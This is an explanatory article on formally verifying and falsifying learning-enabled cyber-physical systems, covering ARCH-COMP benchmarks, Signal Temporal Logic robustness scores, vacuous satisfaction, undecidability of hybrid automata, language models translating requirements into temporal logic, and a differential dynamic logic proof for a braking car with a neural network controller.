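# Formal verification of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems: proving required properties and searching for violations

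## What is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system, and what are the two goals of verifying one?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses a physical process and acts on it. Examples include cars, aircraft, pacemakers and insulin pumps. The system is learning-enabled if at least one part of the software learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. That part is called a learning-enabled component and is usually a neural network. An experience report, *Tools for Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a typical example, a lane follower for a car. Developers train it on a stream of road images paired with a human driver's steering, acceleration and braking.

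Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a model of such a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The model normally contains a network that has finished training. The definition in DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, a US defence research programme, also covers components that keep learning during operation, but DARPA notes that current assurance practice assumes a system stops learning once deployed.

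### A car following another car

Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed on a clear road and keeps its distance from any car in front. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes it as one of twelve problems set for four verification tools in a yearly friendly competition. The problem is small enough to describe completely.

The plant, meaning the physical process under control, consists of two cars on a straight road. Each has a position, a velocity $v$ and an acceleration $a$, and the acceleration changes according to

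$$\dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2,$$

where the dot denotes a rate of change, $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration and the last term is air drag. The car therefore does not obey a command at once. Its acceleration drifts towards the commanded value over roughly half a second.

The controller of the following car is a neural network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and computes the commanded acceleration. That command changes the car's motion, which changes the network's next inputs, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. On a real car, a sensor such as a radar sits between the plant and the controller. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, includes a sensor model and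 measurement noise in its diagram of cruise control. The benchmark has neither, so a proof about it assumes perfect measurements.

In the test scenario both cars are driving safely when the lead car starts to brake, with a commanded acceleration of −2. The lead car starts somewhere between positions 90 and 110 at a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the follower between positions 10 and 11 at a speed between 30 and 30.2 (metres and metres per second). For the next 5 seconds the distance must stay at or above

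$$D_{\text{safe}} = 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}},$$

where $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the follower's speed. At 30 metres per second that comes to 52 metres. The cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart, so there is room to spare, and breaking the rule is still a long way from a crash.

Even a controller that never reacted to the car in front would meet this requirement for the 5 seconds tested. In the worst combination of starting values, the cars are 79 metres apart, with the lead car at 32 m/s and the follower at 30.2 m/s. If the follower holds its speed while the lead car brakes, the equations give a distance of about 67 metres after 5 seconds, well above the required 52.3. The distance falls below the limit only after about 6.6 seconds, so the same controller would fail a 7-second test. Any verdict on this system therefore applies only to these starting ranges, this braking manoeuvre and these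 5 seconds.

### Proving and searching

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define the two goals side by side. Let $M$ be the model, $X_0$ the set of starting states, $u$ an input signal from outside (here, the lead car's braking command) and $\varphi$ the specification, which is true or false of each run. Verification aims at a proof that

$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and all } u:\quad \varphi(u, M(x_0,u)) \text{ is true.}$$

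Falsification aims to show that

$$\text{there exist } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and } u \text{ such that}\quad \varphi(u, M(x_0,u)) \text{ is false.}$$

Each statement is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true, but the first takes far more work to establish. One counterexample proves the second, meaning a start and an input that make the distance fall below the limit. Anyone with the model can check it by replaying the run. The first statement covers all of the infinitely many points in a four-dimensional box of starting positions and speeds. Simulating just ten values of each of the four quantities takes 10,000 runs and still leaves gaps between the grid points. Bohrer and Platzer (2021) write in *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* that a theorem can cover uncountably many behaviours, while testing inherently covers finitely many.

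If the follower holds its speed, a smaller starting gap, a faster follower or a slower lead car can only make the outcome worse, so checking the start with the smallest gap, fastest follower and slowest lead car covers every start in the box. This reasoning doesn't work when a neural network controls the follower, because a slightly larger gap might make the network brake harder or accelerate, and nobody knows in advance which start is the worst.

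People often describe the second goal as finding out whether any constraint is violated. A counterexample proves that one is. Showing that none is violated requires establishing a claim about all behaviours, the same claim that verification tries to prove. A search can do this only by being exhaustive, which makes it a proof. It must either visit every behaviour of a model that has finitely many, or handle whole sets of states at a time and leave none out. A search that stops earlier without finding a violation leaves the question open, as does a failed attempt at a proof. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan call both outcomes inconclusive.

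### Forbidden states and required behaviour

Requirements also differ in what they demand. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this distinction exact for infinite runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation could turn into a run satisfying the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it. "The distance never falls below the limit" is a safety property, because there is an identifiable moment at which the distance falls below the limit. "The car eventually gets back to its set speed" is a liveness property, because even after an hour at the wrong speed the car might still get there.

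A deadline turns a requirement that something good eventually happen into a safety property. For example, another problem in the ARCH-COMP report requires a small wheeled vehicle to reach a box around the origin within 10 seconds. Although this would ordinarily be called required behaviour, it is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because once the 10 seconds are over, nothing the vehicle does can make up for missing the deadline.

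Proving properties and searching for violations are goals that apply to both safety and liveness properties. One can try to prove that the distance rule holds or look for a run that breaks it, and do the same for the return to the set speed. A finite run can refute the distance rule, but refuting a liveness property requires an infinite run, such as a cycle of speeds that provably repeats for ever without settling, so a finite simulation is not enough by itself. Alpern and Schneider note that a safety proof relies on an invariant, a condition that no step can break, and a liveness proof on a well-foundedness argument, which typically tracks a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever.

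Most real requirements combine the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The software newsletter Computer Things says that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, which holds for a database or a parked car but not for many physical systems. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a pendulum balanced above its pivot starts about 60 degrees off the vertical and must lean no further than 57 degrees between 0.5 and 1 second later. If the controller applies no torque, gravity pulls the pendulum further over and it violates the requirement.

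### Verified, falsified, unknown

The tools in the competition give one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the tool proved the property for the whole starting set, "falsified" means that it found a counterexample, and "unknown" means that it did neither. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model, and complete if it eventually proves every property that is true of the model. It is easy to achieve only one of these, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "verified" is complete.

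Counterexamples must be sound too, because a simulator advances in small steps with rounding errors, and a run that barely crosses a limit in simulation may not cross it in the model. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, starts with random simulations. If one breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting a violation. This method showed that a flight controller for a simplified airplane violates its requirement. CORA also verified the cruise control benchmark.

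An "unknown" verdict usually comes from over-approximation. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) explains that the exact set of states a continuous system can reach cannot be computed in practice, so tools compute a larger set that is sure to contain them. If the larger set contains no forbidden states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the system may be able to reach them, or they may be there only because of the over-approximation. On a spacecraft docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, yet CORA's computed set grew too large to be useful, and the resulting "unknown" verdict is very little evidence about whether the spacecraft is safe.

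A proof may cover only some of the starting states in the original problem. CORA's developers could verify one benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40 percent of its length. The proof therefore covers less than 3 percent of the original volume of starting states.

### Why no algorithm settles every case

Better engineering can make "unknown" results rarer but cannot eliminate them, because the systems being verified are hybrid, meaning that their models combine continuous motion with discrete switches. The standard example, a thermostat, is modeled with one set of equations for when the heater is on, another for when it is off, and a rule for switching between them. Cruise control is also hybrid, because the cars move smoothly while the command jumps to a new value every 0.1 seconds.

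*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) examines for which hybrid systems an algorithm can always determine whether a given state is reachable. Such an algorithm exists for timed automata, which are finite state machines with clocks that all run at the same rate. No such algorithm can exist for timed automata with even one added stopwatch, a clock that the machine can pause without resetting.

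The proof uses an automaton with clocks and a stopwatch to simulate a two-counter machine, a program that can only add one to a counter, subtract one, and test for zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can tell for every one of them whether it ever halts. Henzinger and colleagues store a counter with value $n$ as a clock reading of $2^{1-n}$, so that 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Subtracting one then means doubling a clock reading, which the stopwatch makes possible. Suppose that the clock shows ½ at the start of a round lasting 4 time units. The automaton copies ½ to the stopwatch and pauses it. The clock reaches 4 after 3½ units, and the stopwatch then starts again and runs for the remaining ½, ending at 1. To add one, the automaton guesses half the reading, doubles the guess and checks that the result matches the original reading.

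If we label the halting state "unsafe", an algorithm that decided safety for all such automata would also decide halting, which is impossible. The construction only needs numbers between 0 and 2, however large the counters grow, because it encodes larger counter values as smaller fractions.

The asymmetry between the two goals also appears in computation. For the simple class of systems that Henzinger and colleagues studied, where rates of change stay within fixed intervals, a procedure can compute the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on. It will find an unsafe state if one is reachable, but it may run forever if none is.

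A time limit does not always make reachability decidable, because a hybrid system can switch any number of times within a finite period. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011), in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, proved that in this same class reachability within a time limit becomes decidable if no variable can decrease while time passes, but stays undecidable if variables can both rise and fall. The cruise controller acts only about fifty times in 5 seconds, so its difficulty comes from the nonlinear motion and the network rather than from endless switching.

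These theorems rule out a single algorithm for all systems, but a proof for a particular car is still possible, and tools find such proofs routinely. Every method has to make a trade-off, however. Theorem proving is not fully automatic, and Bohrer and Platzer accept that proofs in their expressive logics need human insight to scale. Reachability analysis, which computes the over-approximated sets, is not guaranteed to give an answer. Simulation-based search cannot establish a claim about all behaviours, but it can treat the system as a black box. Corso, Moss and colleagues justify that choice in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* by arguing that systems are often too complex to verify formally at all.

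### What a learned component adds

All of these limits apply equally to a controller written by hand. Learning adds other problems, the first of which is that the controller's logic is no longer readable. A programmer's cruise control might contain a line that applies the brakes when the distance falls below a threshold, and a proof can start from that line. The benchmark network has about 1,800 weights and biases, and none of them represents a threshold. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes a clash between two traditions, in which machine learning had advanced through statistical methods whose decisions are hard to explain, and formal methods had advanced through symbolic methods in which every operation has a precise meaning.

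Developers use learned components where rules are hard to write. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* project gives this reason for using them in autonomous vehicles, and adds that training data cannot cover all possible cases. Good behaviour on one input is also not reliable evidence of good behaviour on similar inputs, since a barely perceptible change to an image can make a well-trained network misclassify it.

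Image inputs also make it hard to state the property to be verified, even before any computation. The cruise control network has five inputs, and four intervals describe all the relevant starting states. The lane follower's input is a camera image with thousands of pixels, and nobody has a formula for the set of images that a road can produce, so "for all inputs" doesn't refer to a definite set.

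Newer designs add foundation models, large general-purpose networks that interpret scenes and plan. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn that a strong benchmark score for one such model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, because information and assumptions can get lost at every boundary between perception, planning and action. Xiang and colleagues had already called it unrealistic to expect anyone ever to verify every part of an autonomous system. They thought it more promising to surround the learned parts with monitors and safety architectures that check the system while it runs.

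## How is a requirement written so that a machine can check it?

The cruise control rule requires the distance to stay at or above $D_{\text{safe}}$ for 5 seconds. Ordinary algebra can express the inequality, but temporal logics add symbols for conditions such as "at every moment of the next 5 seconds". *On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (2026) traces most languages for such requirements back to linear temporal logic (LTL), which can state the order of true-or-false events but not how much time passes between them. Metric temporal logic added time limits, and Signal Temporal Logic (STL) added real-valued signals, such as a speed or a pressure.

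### Formulas and scores

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define STL by a short grammar. It has two basic formulas, the constant "true" and the atom $\mu$, and three ways to build a larger formula out of existing ones $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$:

$$\neg\varphi_1, \qquad \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2, \qquad \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2 .$$

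The atom $\mu$ is an inequality $h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \ge 0$ about the signals $\mathbf{x}$ at a single moment. For cruise control it is $D - 10 - 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}} \ge 0$, where $D$ is the distance. The symbols $\neg$ and $\wedge$ mean "not" and "and", and together they can express "or" and "if ... then". The last form, "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", requires $\varphi_2$ to be true at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and $\varphi_1$ to hold until then.

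"Eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) and "always" ($\mathbf{G}$) are abbreviations:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi = \text{true}\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi, \qquad \mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi = \neg\,\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\neg\varphi .$$

"Always" means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the window, and the distance rule becomes $\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}(D - 10 - 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}} \ge 0)$.

Operators can also nest. The yearly competition has a separate category for falsification, and its problems, as Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues describe in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (2026), include a neural network that holds a magnet in mid-air at a reference position. If $e$ is the position error and $\delta$ the tolerance (0.065 when the reference is 2), the requirement is

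$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,37]}\big(e > \delta \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\; e < \delta\big).$$

Whenever the magnet's position is out of tolerance, a period of at least 1 second within tolerance must begin within the next 2 seconds. The outer window ends at 37 seconds because a run lasts 40 seconds and the inner operators depend on positions up to 3 seconds later.

A true-or-false verdict treats a car that stays just under a speed limit like one that never comes near it. STL therefore has a second reading, which assigns a number to each formula and run. This robustness value $\rho$ is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. The rules follow the grammar:

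$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu,t) &= h(\mathbf{x}(t))\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,t) &= \inf_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,t) &= \sup_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi_1\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\varphi_2,t) &= \sup_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\inf_{t''\in[t,t']}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
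\end{aligned}
$$

Here inf and sup are in effect the smallest and largest values over the window. The value of "and" is the smaller of its two parts' values, the value of "always" is the smallest value over the window, and the value of "eventually" is the largest.

"Until" combines all of these. Suppose that a car must stay at or below a speed of 30 until it is at least 100 metres past a school, and must get that far within 60 seconds. It passes the school at a top speed of 28 and accelerates to 50 once it is 110 metres beyond. At the 110-metre mark, the car has 10 metres to spare on distance and 2 on speed, so that moment scores 2, the smaller of the two. Earlier moments score no higher, and later ones score lower because they include the acceleration, so the run scores +2.

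Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through AT1, a requirement on a simulated car with automatic transmission. The car starts from rest, the inputs are throttle and brake, and the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds:

$$\varphi_{\text{AT1}} = \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120), \qquad \rho = \inf_{t\in[0,20]}\big(120 - \text{speed}(t)\big) = 120 - \text{peak speed}.$$

In one run, the throttle is fully open for about 17 seconds and then eases off. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the run scores about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after second 20, but this does not count because the window has ended. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 at second 20 and the score is about −0.2, so this run is a counterexample. The two runs have opposite verdicts, but their scores show how close they are, and a search tool can use the scores to move towards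 a violation.

A score of exactly zero can occur whether the requirement is met or violated. Khandait and colleagues write AT1 with a strict inequality, $v < 120$, while the version above also allows $v = 120$. A peak of exactly 120 scores zero under both versions but violates only the strict one.

### True for the wrong reason

AT6a, a requirement on the same car, limits the road speed $v$ on condition that the engine speed $\omega$ stays low:

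$$(\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\;\omega < 3000) \;\rightarrow\; (\mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}\; v < 35).$$

In logic, "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so it is true whenever P is false. A driver who takes the engine past 3000 revolutions per minute therefore satisfies AT6a at any road speed. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

The robustness value makes such runs look especially good. "Or" takes the larger of two scores, so

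$$\rho = \max\big(\text{peak } \omega \text{ in 30 s} - 3000,\;\; 35 - \text{peak } v \text{ in 4 s}\big).$$

Suppose one car revs to 4500 rpm and reaches a speed of 50 within 4 seconds. It scores max(1500, −15) = +1500, even though it exceeded the speed limit by 15. A second car never exceeds 2900 rpm or a speed of 30, and it scores max(−100, 5) = +5. The faster car gets the larger score, partly because the formula treats a difference of one rpm as equal to a difference of one unit of speed.

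Because the condition on engine speed covers 30 seconds and the speed limit covers only 4, a car that goes too fast in second 3 still meets the requirement if its engine speed breaks the condition in second 25.

The formula is right if the engineers wanted to limit only gently driven cars. But hard-driven runs then satisfy it automatically, so they are no evidence that the limit holds, and a thousand "satisfied" verdicts may include none that tested it. For AT6a, the falsification tool ATheNA adds a hand-made score that pulls the average throttle towards 45 percent and keeps braking low, presumably because harder throttle would take the engine past 3000 rpm. A simpler safeguard is to count the runs that meet the formula's condition by staying below that engine speed. If no run can meet the condition, a verifier can prove the formula whether or not the car keeps to the limit, so the proof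 is sound but gives no evidence that it does.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Perception is harder to specify than speed or engine speed, which are numbers that the model computes. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) discusses an emergency braking system in which a neural network detects vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Specifying that network would require a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian.

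Each image has 1000 by 600 pixels with three colour values, and each value can take 256 levels, so there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible images, a number with more than 4.3 million digits. A single condition can cover that many cases, just as one inequality can cover infinitely many speeds, but nobody knows a condition on pixel values that separates a person in a raincoat from a lamp post. Seshia and colleagues call a formal definition of each type of road user extremely difficult, if not impossible. Machine learning usually relies on labelled examples instead, which do not specify the correct answer for unlabelled images.

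In 2017 Seshia and colleagues proposed changing the problem and specifying the whole system instead. A car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}(\text{speed} > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \text{distance to nearest object} \ge d_{\min}).$$

A parked car satisfies this formula vacuously, as intended. The formula refers to neither images nor a network, so if the network mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian and the car still keeps its distance, the car has met the requirement. Zheng and colleagues also hold that safety requirements concern objects and their relations rather than pixels.

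This makes the requirement easy to write but the model hard to build. "Distance" in the formula is the true distance, not the network's estimate, so the model must contain the street, the objects in it and the images that the camera would produce. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables of city traffic, and they consider modelling a sensor such as a lidar a major technical challenge. If the model allows other road users to do anything, the verifier reports many collisions that would never happen. Someone still has to decide what the simulated pedestrians look like and how they move, and the formula doesn't show these choices because they are made in the model.

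The lack of a specification also makes large systems harder to verify. Engineers normally verify a large system in parts, each against its own specification, and then show that the parts together meet the overall requirement. They cannot do this with a perception network that has no specification, so they have to analyse it together with everything around it. Such networks can be large, with up to 60 million parameters in Seshia and colleagues' experiments.

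Researchers have proposed partial remedies. For testing, Seshia and colleagues think a "likely" specification, which a program infers from observed behaviour, could suffice. Zheng and colleagues want an explicit contract at the network's output. Along with the label "pedestrian", the network would have to output the supporting evidence, the place and time for which the label is valid, an uncertainty estimate and the conditions under which it is reliable. When those conditions fail, the network would have to output "unknown". Such a contract can limit how often and how badly the network errs, but it does not define a pedestrian.

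### Language models as translators

Most requirements begin as prose, and few engineers can write temporal logic. Researchers have therefore tried to have large language models do the translation. For STL the model has to get numbers right as well as logic. "Within half an hour, climb above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more" becomes

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,1800]}\big(\text{altitude} > 3048.0 \;\wedge\; \text{speed} \ge 102.89\big)$$

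in seconds, metres and metres per second. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small model to leave such conversions to ordinary calculation tools. On their English test set its formulas matched the reference in 51 percent of cases, against 26 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Two correct formulas can look different, however, so people also judged the meaning of 100 sampled translations from each model. Both models then scored 53 percent. Automatic matching had been unfair to the general-purpose model, but even by human judgement nearly half the formulas were wrong.

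Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had better results with plain LTL. They gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models released in 2025, ran each combination five times and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63 percent for GPT 5-mini to 83 percent for GPT 5.2. Length mattered less than structure. All the models handled a long requirement with several stopping conditions every time, while only 17 percent of the formulas were right for a short one that permits manual override except under two conditions, $e$ and $h$. A typical wrong answer was

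$$\mathbf{G}\big((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,p\big),$$

which means that if automatic mode $a$ is on and neither exception applies, then override $p$ is permitted at the next step ($\mathbf{X}$). When an exception does apply, the "if" part is false and the formula is true whatever happens. A system that permits override in exactly the forbidden situations satisfies it vacuously, as a revving car satisfies AT6a.

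Checking every formula by hand removes much of the benefit of automatic translation, and automatic checks have so far been only partly reliable. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines two such checks. In the first, one language model translates the formula back into English and another compares the result with the original. The second repeats the translation five times and measures how often the formulas agree in meaning. GPT-5.2, with twenty examples in its prompt, got 48 percent of translations wrong. Disagreement was a useful warning, since 78 percent of the inconsistent STL translations were wrong, but so were 37.5 percent of the consistent ones. Some of these errors come from the benchmark, which pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

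Wang and colleagues' system withholds doubtful formulas. When they set it to accept wrong formulas for at most 10 percent of all inputs, on average, it accepted about 35 percent of the STL translations. Because the limit applies to all inputs rather than only to the accepted ones, nearly three in ten of the accepted formulas could still be wrong.

In the most realistic test, *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translated 108 sections of Virginia's driving code into LTL for finite runs. The sections average 273 words, compared with 9 in a common benchmark. Two language models, each at a low and a high randomness setting, write four candidate formulas for each section. A program converts each formula into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula, and finds runs on which the candidates give different results. A language model then judges whether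 each of these runs obeys the law's text, and the candidates are revised. In the first drafts, all four formulas had the same meaning for only 25 percent of the sections, compared with 87 percent of the benchmark sentences. The process stops when the formulas all agree, so it can't detect a mistake that all four share.

The process converged for 107 sections, and one of the resulting formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human raters judged whether one of the shortest runs that violate the formula also breaks the law, and in 89 cases (84 percent) it did. The main limitation was the vocabulary, a list of 352 basic propositions that a language model had drawn up. For example, the section on aggressive driving, which describes speeding, following too closely and other offences, became "always not aggressive driving". This formula is correct but nearly useless, because someone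 still has to define aggressive driving in terms of measurable signals.

The raters' check can also expose only formulas that are too strict. One that is too lenient passes, as the translation of the rule on emergency vehicles shows:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\phi_1 \wedge \neg\text{officer}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}(\phi_2 \wedge ((\phi_2\,\mathbf{U}\,\phi_3) \vee \mathbf{G}\,\phi_2))\big).$$

Here $\phi_1$ means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, $\phi_2$ that the car has stopped at the roadside, clear of any junction, and $\phi_3$ that $\phi_1$ has ended or an officer is directing traffic. Saha and colleagues present this as an example of the method's strengths, and a car that never pulls over violates both the formula and the law. But the "eventually" has no deadline, so a driver who ignores the ambulance and parks at the roadside ten minutes later satisfies the formula,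 because by then the car has stopped and no ambulance is approaching. Raters would notice this only if they also saw runs that the formula accepts, which Saha and colleagues suggest for future evaluations. To repair the formula, someone would have to choose a number of seconds for "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", because the law does not give one.

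## How can a theorem prover show that a system is safe for all time?

CORA's proof for the cruise control benchmark covers 5 seconds of driving. To cover an hour in the same way, CORA would have to follow a set of states through 36,000 control cycles, and the over-approximation can grow in each one. A theorem prover instead shows that a condition, the invariant, holds at the start and that one control cycle cannot break it, without having to work out where the car will be. The same argument applies to every later cycle, so the proof covers a drive of any length.

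### Programs that contain physics

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for describing a controller together with the physical process it controls, and for proving claims about every run of the two. André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, developed it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, list the parts that make up a dL program:

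| Notation | Effect | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| $x := e$ | sets $x$ to the value of $e$ | $a := -b$ (brake) |
| $x := *$ | sets $x$ to any number at all | $a := *$ (an unknown controller) |
| $?Q$ | continues only if $Q$ is true | $?(v \le 5)$ |
| $x' = f \;\&\; Q$ | lets $x$ change at rate $f$, for any length of time, while $Q$ is true | $x' = v,\; v' = a \;\&\; v \ge 0$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ | accelerate or brake |
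| $\alpha;\beta$ | runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ | decide, then drive |
| $\alpha^*$ | repeats $\alpha$ any number of times | the control loop |

Several of these leave something unspecified, such as which option the controller takes or how long the car drives before the next decision, so a proof has to cover every possibility.

The formula $[\alpha]\psi$ means that $\psi$ is true after every run of $\alpha$. A run can end at any moment while a differential equation is being followed, and a loop can end after any cycle, so $\psi$ must be true at every moment of the drive. The formula $\langle\alpha\rangle\psi$ means that at least one run ends with $\psi$ true, which is useful for showing that a system can reach a goal.

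KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, takes programs apart with rules such as

$$[\alpha;\beta]\psi \leftrightarrow [\alpha][\beta]\psi, \qquad [\alpha\cup\beta]\psi \leftrightarrow [\alpha]\psi \wedge [\beta]\psi, \qquad [?Q]\psi \leftrightarrow (Q \rightarrow \psi).$$

By the middle rule, a controller that may do either of two things is safe only if both are safe. Once the rules have removed every program, a set of polynomial inequalities over the real numbers typically remains, and KeYmaera X passes these to an outside solver such as Z3 or Wolfram Engine. In their report on the theorem-proving category of the ARCH-COMP competition, Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe these solvers as trusted, which means that an error in one of them could lead KeYmaera X to accept a false theorem. A verified replacement is under development.

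Under the rule for tests, a claim can be vacuously true, as in AT6a. If a controller can only accelerate, and only when the speed is at most 5, the program has no runs from higher speeds, so the claim that the car never hits anything is vacuously true there. A sensible model therefore includes an option that is always available, usually braking in the case of a car.

### A proof for a braking car

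A car at position $x$ drives at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at $m$. At least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, its controller chooses between braking at rate $b$ and accelerating at rate $A$, and it may accelerate only if a guard $G$ holds. The claim that the car never passes $m$ is

$$v^2 \le 2b(m-x) \wedge v \ge 0 \;\rightarrow\; \Big[\Big(\big((?G;\, a:=A)\cup a:=-b\big);\; t:=0;\; \{x'=v,\, v'=a,\, t'=1 \;\&\; v\ge 0 \wedge t\le\varepsilon\}\Big)^*\Big]\; x \le m,$$

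where $b$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive and $A$ is not negative. The clock $t$ forces a new decision after at most $\varepsilon$ seconds, and the condition $v \ge 0$ keeps a braking car from rolling backwards.

The invariant is $v^2 \le 2b(m-x)$. Dividing by $2b$ gives $v^2/2b \le m-x$, which means that the distance the car needs to stop is no more than the distance it has left. At 20 metres per second with $b = 5$, the stopping distance is 400/10 = 40 metres.

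To prove a claim about a loop, KeYmaera X needs three facts about the invariant. It must hold at the start, which the formula assumes. It must imply safety, which it does because $v^2$ is never negative, so $m-x$ cannot be negative either. One control cycle must also preserve it, and the rule for $\cup$ requires separate proofs of this for braking and accelerating.

Under braking, the speed changes at rate $-b$ and the position at rate $v$, so

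$$\frac{d}{dt}\,v^2 = 2v\cdot(-b) = -2bv, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\,2b(m-x) = -2bv.$$

Both sides of the invariant fall at the same rate, so if the inequality held when braking began, it still holds. This step uses only rates of change, not a formula for the car's position over time, so the same technique works for differential equations with no closed-form solution.

Acceleration can break the invariant, and the guard has to prevent that. After $t$ seconds of accelerating, the car has speed $v+At$ and has covered $vt+\tfrac12At^2$, so the invariant requires

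$$(v+At)^2 \le 2b\big(m-x-vt-\tfrac12At^2\big).$$

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

$$2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(At^2+2vt).$$

The right-hand side grows with $t$, so the worst case is a full cycle of $\varepsilon$ seconds. The guard is therefore

$$G:\quad 2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon v).$$

With $v=20$, $b=5$, $A=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the right-hand side is 400 + 7 × 4.02 = 428.14, so the car may accelerate only if it is at least 42.8 metres from the obstacle. A direct calculation gives the same distance. In 0.1 seconds the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second, and it then needs another 40.8 metres to stop. If it accelerated for one cycle from 42.5 metres away, it would have about 30 centimetres too little room to stop.

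The derivation doesn't use these numbers, so one theorem covers every combination of brakes, engine and reaction time. It applies to both a loaded lorry and a sports car, as long as the value of $b$ is right for each.

The theorem assumes that the brakes act at once. With the half-second lag of the cruise control benchmark, a car at 20 metres per second needs about 49 metres to stop instead of 40. If the car began to brake 42.8 metres from the obstacle, it would hit the obstacle at about 8 metres per second. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to this car, because its equations leave out the lag.

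### Putting a network in control

The proof does not depend on why the controller brakes or accelerates. It still holds if the accelerating option allows any value between $-b$ and $A$, because a car with room for full acceleration also has room for any lower value. The result is a control envelope, a set of permitted actions for each state. The proof covers any network that stays inside the envelope, even if its developers also trained it for other goals, such as comfort or fuel economy. They can either show in advance that the network never leaves the envelope or prevent it from leaving during operation.

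Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed a method for showing it in advance. They derive one condition from a finished dL proof: in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network must output an action that the envelope permits. For the braking car, the output must either equal $-b$ or, if $G$ holds, lie between $-b$ and $A$, for all $x$ and $v$ with $v^2 \le 2b(m-x)$.

This condition involves only a single evaluation of the network, without time or differential equations, so neural network verifiers can analyse it. Teuber and colleagues proved that if the condition holds, the closed loop containing the network is safe for all time. States outside the invariant don't matter, because a car that starts inside it never leaves it.

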